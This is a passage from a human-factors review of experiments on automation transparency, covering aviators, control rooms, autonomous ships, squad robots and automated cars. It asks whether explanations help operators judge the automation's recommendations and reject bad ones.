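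The combined score is also a doubtful measure of workload. The researchers first reduced the ten measures to seven principal components, statistical summaries whose positive and negative directions are arbitrary. The degrees of freedom for the workload test (1 and 23) suggest that they then merged the seven into a single score. A higher score would mean more workload only if they had first made all the components point the same way, and the report does not describe doing this. The panel clearly changed something about how the aviators worked, but the experiment is weak evidence that it made the work harder.

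The panel could not have helped the aviators catch the software's errors either. It showed why the software would take over a task, but not whether the software was doing that task correctly. For example, a graph of estimated workload would not have shown an aviator whether the software had tuned the radio to the right channel.

Asking aviators for consent before a handover had a clearer effect. They scored .84 for understanding when they controlled the handovers and .64 when the software forced them. For this kind of automation, letting operators refuse a handover may matter more than the explanation.

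*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, a master's thesis by Lehman (2019), found a different result with busy operators. Participants did a simulated military surveillance task and could hand part of the work to automation, which came with three levels of explanation. They trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, but the explanations affected neither their trust nor how often or how quickly they handed work over. Lehman suggests that the main task may have left them too busy to use anything beyond the recommendation. Participants were also reluctant to give up control, even when they ran out of time as a result.

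### Control rooms, ships and air traffic

In control rooms, the benefit seems to depend on what the automation does. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, conclude that operators benefit from seeing how automation works when it runs individual components. But they could not reproduce the benefit in their third experiment, where the automation carried out procedures on its own. This fits the finding, described earlier, that licensed nuclear operators noticed fewer plant problems when separate displays showed the actions of a plant-wide system.

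This may be because a component is easier to check than a procedure. If the display shows that the automation has opened a valve, the operator can look at the flow through it. To check a procedure, the operator has to know which step the automation has reached, why it took the earlier steps and whether the plant has responded as it should. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to systems that carry out procedures, which resemble the self-directing robots and vehicles that many designers now want people to supervise.

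Ship navigators may soon do similar work. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe) describes remote operators who would supervise a ship and assist or take over when necessary. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) studied how transparency affects awareness, workload and performance. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. This trained sample is much larger than the group of four deck officers who tested contrastive explanations, but interpreting a system's information is only part of judging its advice. A navigator could understand exactly why the system proposes a turn and still fail to notice that its estimate of the other ship's speed is wrong.

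In *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, navigators in a full-mission simulator saw a recommended route on an electronic chart. The route either avoided a collision or kept the present course and speed, according to the traffic rules. Afterwards the navigators said how trustworthy and understandable they found the system and suggested improvements. Such opinions can reveal a confusing display, but navigators who find a system trustworthy may be no better at spotting a bad route.

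Air traffic controllers also have to judge proposals, such as a change of course to keep two aircraft apart. In the air traffic experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, greater transparency was associated with fewer conflicts between aircraft. The number of conflicts is closer to what matters in practice than a hit rate, but it does not show how well controllers told good advice from bad, because a controller can reject good advice and still avoid a conflict by finding another safe solution.

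### Squad robots and automated cars

The US Army Research Laboratory's Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated ground robot that travels with soldiers. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested 45 college students, not soldiers, in three groups of 15. The students watched the robot move across a map and answered questions about it. The first group saw only icons for the robot's condition, such as its battery and communications. The second also saw areas that could help or harm the robot, such as rough ground or places within range of enemy shelling. The third saw all of this plus forecasts of the robot's condition and signs of uncertainty.

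Average scores were almost identical (78%, 78% and 76%) on the questions that the researchers used to compare all three groups. Students who saw the hazards were much better at explaining why the robot's resources had fallen (86% and 79%, compared with 31%), but the other group's screen did not contain the answer. Adding forecasts and uncertainty brought no further gain. Workload did not differ significantly, and trust rose only in the group that saw hazards without forecasts.

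These results provide little evidence about misuse or disuse because the students only monitored the robot and never had to approve anything. The later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues with this robot has the same limitation, since its participants also only monitored.

*When more is less*, an experiment from Virginia Tech, tested explanations in a simulated car with level 3 automation, which drives itself in some conditions but requires the driver to take over when prompted. An agent gave 48 participants a low, medium or high level of information, and each participant used both a reliable and an unreliable version of the agent. The level of information affected how quickly they took over, how well they kept to their lane and how smoothly they drove. Those with medium information reported more trust, lower workload and better awareness, but only when the agent was reliable.

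Participants also took longer to take over with the reliable agent. They may have been paying less attention to the road because the agent had worked well, much as operators check a reliable recommender less. Participants also thought the reliable agent was more accurate, so the delay is a reason not to judge a display by ratings alone.

Drivers who receive messages usually have nothing to accept or reject, unlike operators who judge a recommendation. A message about roadworks ahead is useful if it prepares the driver to steer within a few seconds, and the driver can check it by looking through the windscreen. An operator who chooses between two drones has longer to decide but may have no direct view of either. Gegoff and colleagues found some evidence that extra information helps only alongside a recommendation, so results from monitoring and driving may not apply to advice, or vice versa.

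The car experiment also does not show that designers should aim for a medium amount of information. The medium display was the slowest in the vehicle task, and the two medium levels have little in common.

### Which differences matter

| Setting | What the display explained | Time available | Could operators check a wrong recommendation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle task | The calculation behind one choice | 12 to 60 seconds, usually with no other task | Yes, against the map | More good advice accepted, no reliable change in bad advice rejected |
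| Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues | Estimated workload and thresholds for automation | Seconds, with up to four tasks running | The suggestions were not right or wrong | Higher combined workload score, similar ratings |
| Control rooms, Skraaning and Jamieson | The automation's workings | Continuous work | More easily for components than for procedures | Benefit for components but not for procedures |
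| Squad robot, Boyce and colleagues | Hazards, forecasts and uncertainty | Continuous monitoring, with stops for questions | There was no recommendation | No clear gain on shared questions |
| Automated car, *When more is less* | What the in-car agent told the driver | Seconds to take over | Usually no recommendation, but the road was visible | Medium level rated best when reliable |

Some of the results only appear to disagree. The squad-robot and aviator studies examined understanding and workload, not whether people could reject bad advice, so they cannot contradict experiments that tested that ability. The aviators' ratings are also compatible with the vehicle task, where the fuller display lowered workload only slightly.

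Competing work probably explains some of the remaining differences. A lack of time alone does not account for why an explanation would do harm, because the hurried students in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment still benefited from a fuller one. An explanation may do harm when it also takes the operator's eyes off something urgent. The aviators' panel and the nuclear operators' separate displays both gave them another place to look, whereas the graph in the vehicle task is part of the only job on the screen. This remains a guess, because nobody has yet moved the same explanation from a separate panel into the main display in these settings.

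Expertise alone cannot explain the pattern. The instructor pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment were at least as specialised as the army aviators, and they benefited from seeing their aid's confidence level. They could use that information to reverse a decision, whereas the aviators could do little with theirs except agree or refuse to hand over a task. How useful the information was therefore seems a better explanation than the amount of training, though the two studies also differ in almost every other respect.

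A direct test would give students and trained operators the same recommender and the same explanation. Half of each group would only judge the recommendations, while the other half would also monitor a second vehicle. If the explanation slowed only the people monitoring a second vehicle, the competing work would be responsible. If it helped only the trained operators reject bad advice, their knowledge would be responsible.

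### Systems in service

All the experiments described so far took place in laboratories, in simulators or online. None followed operators who used explanations in their daily work. Van de Merwe and colleagues would have included studies from operational settings in their review, but all 17 they found took place in controlled ones. Their search ended in January 2021 and excluded technical reports, so it would have missed later studies and any company or military evaluations published as such reports.

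Field evidence would be slow to collect. Suppose a supervisor receives 20 recommendations per shift from an aid that is right 98% of the time. The supervisor would see a bad recommendation about once every two and a half shifts, and would need about 50 shifts to see 20 of them. Operators would also often not learn whether a recommendation they rejected was wrong, because the vehicle never carried it out.

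An organisation could partly solve that problem by replaying rejected recommendations in a simulator, as Jiang and colleagues did with the paths their robot might have taken. It could also give the explanations to a randomly chosen half of its operators first and compare the two groups over several months, which would be long enough to see whether people still read the explanations once they are no longer new.
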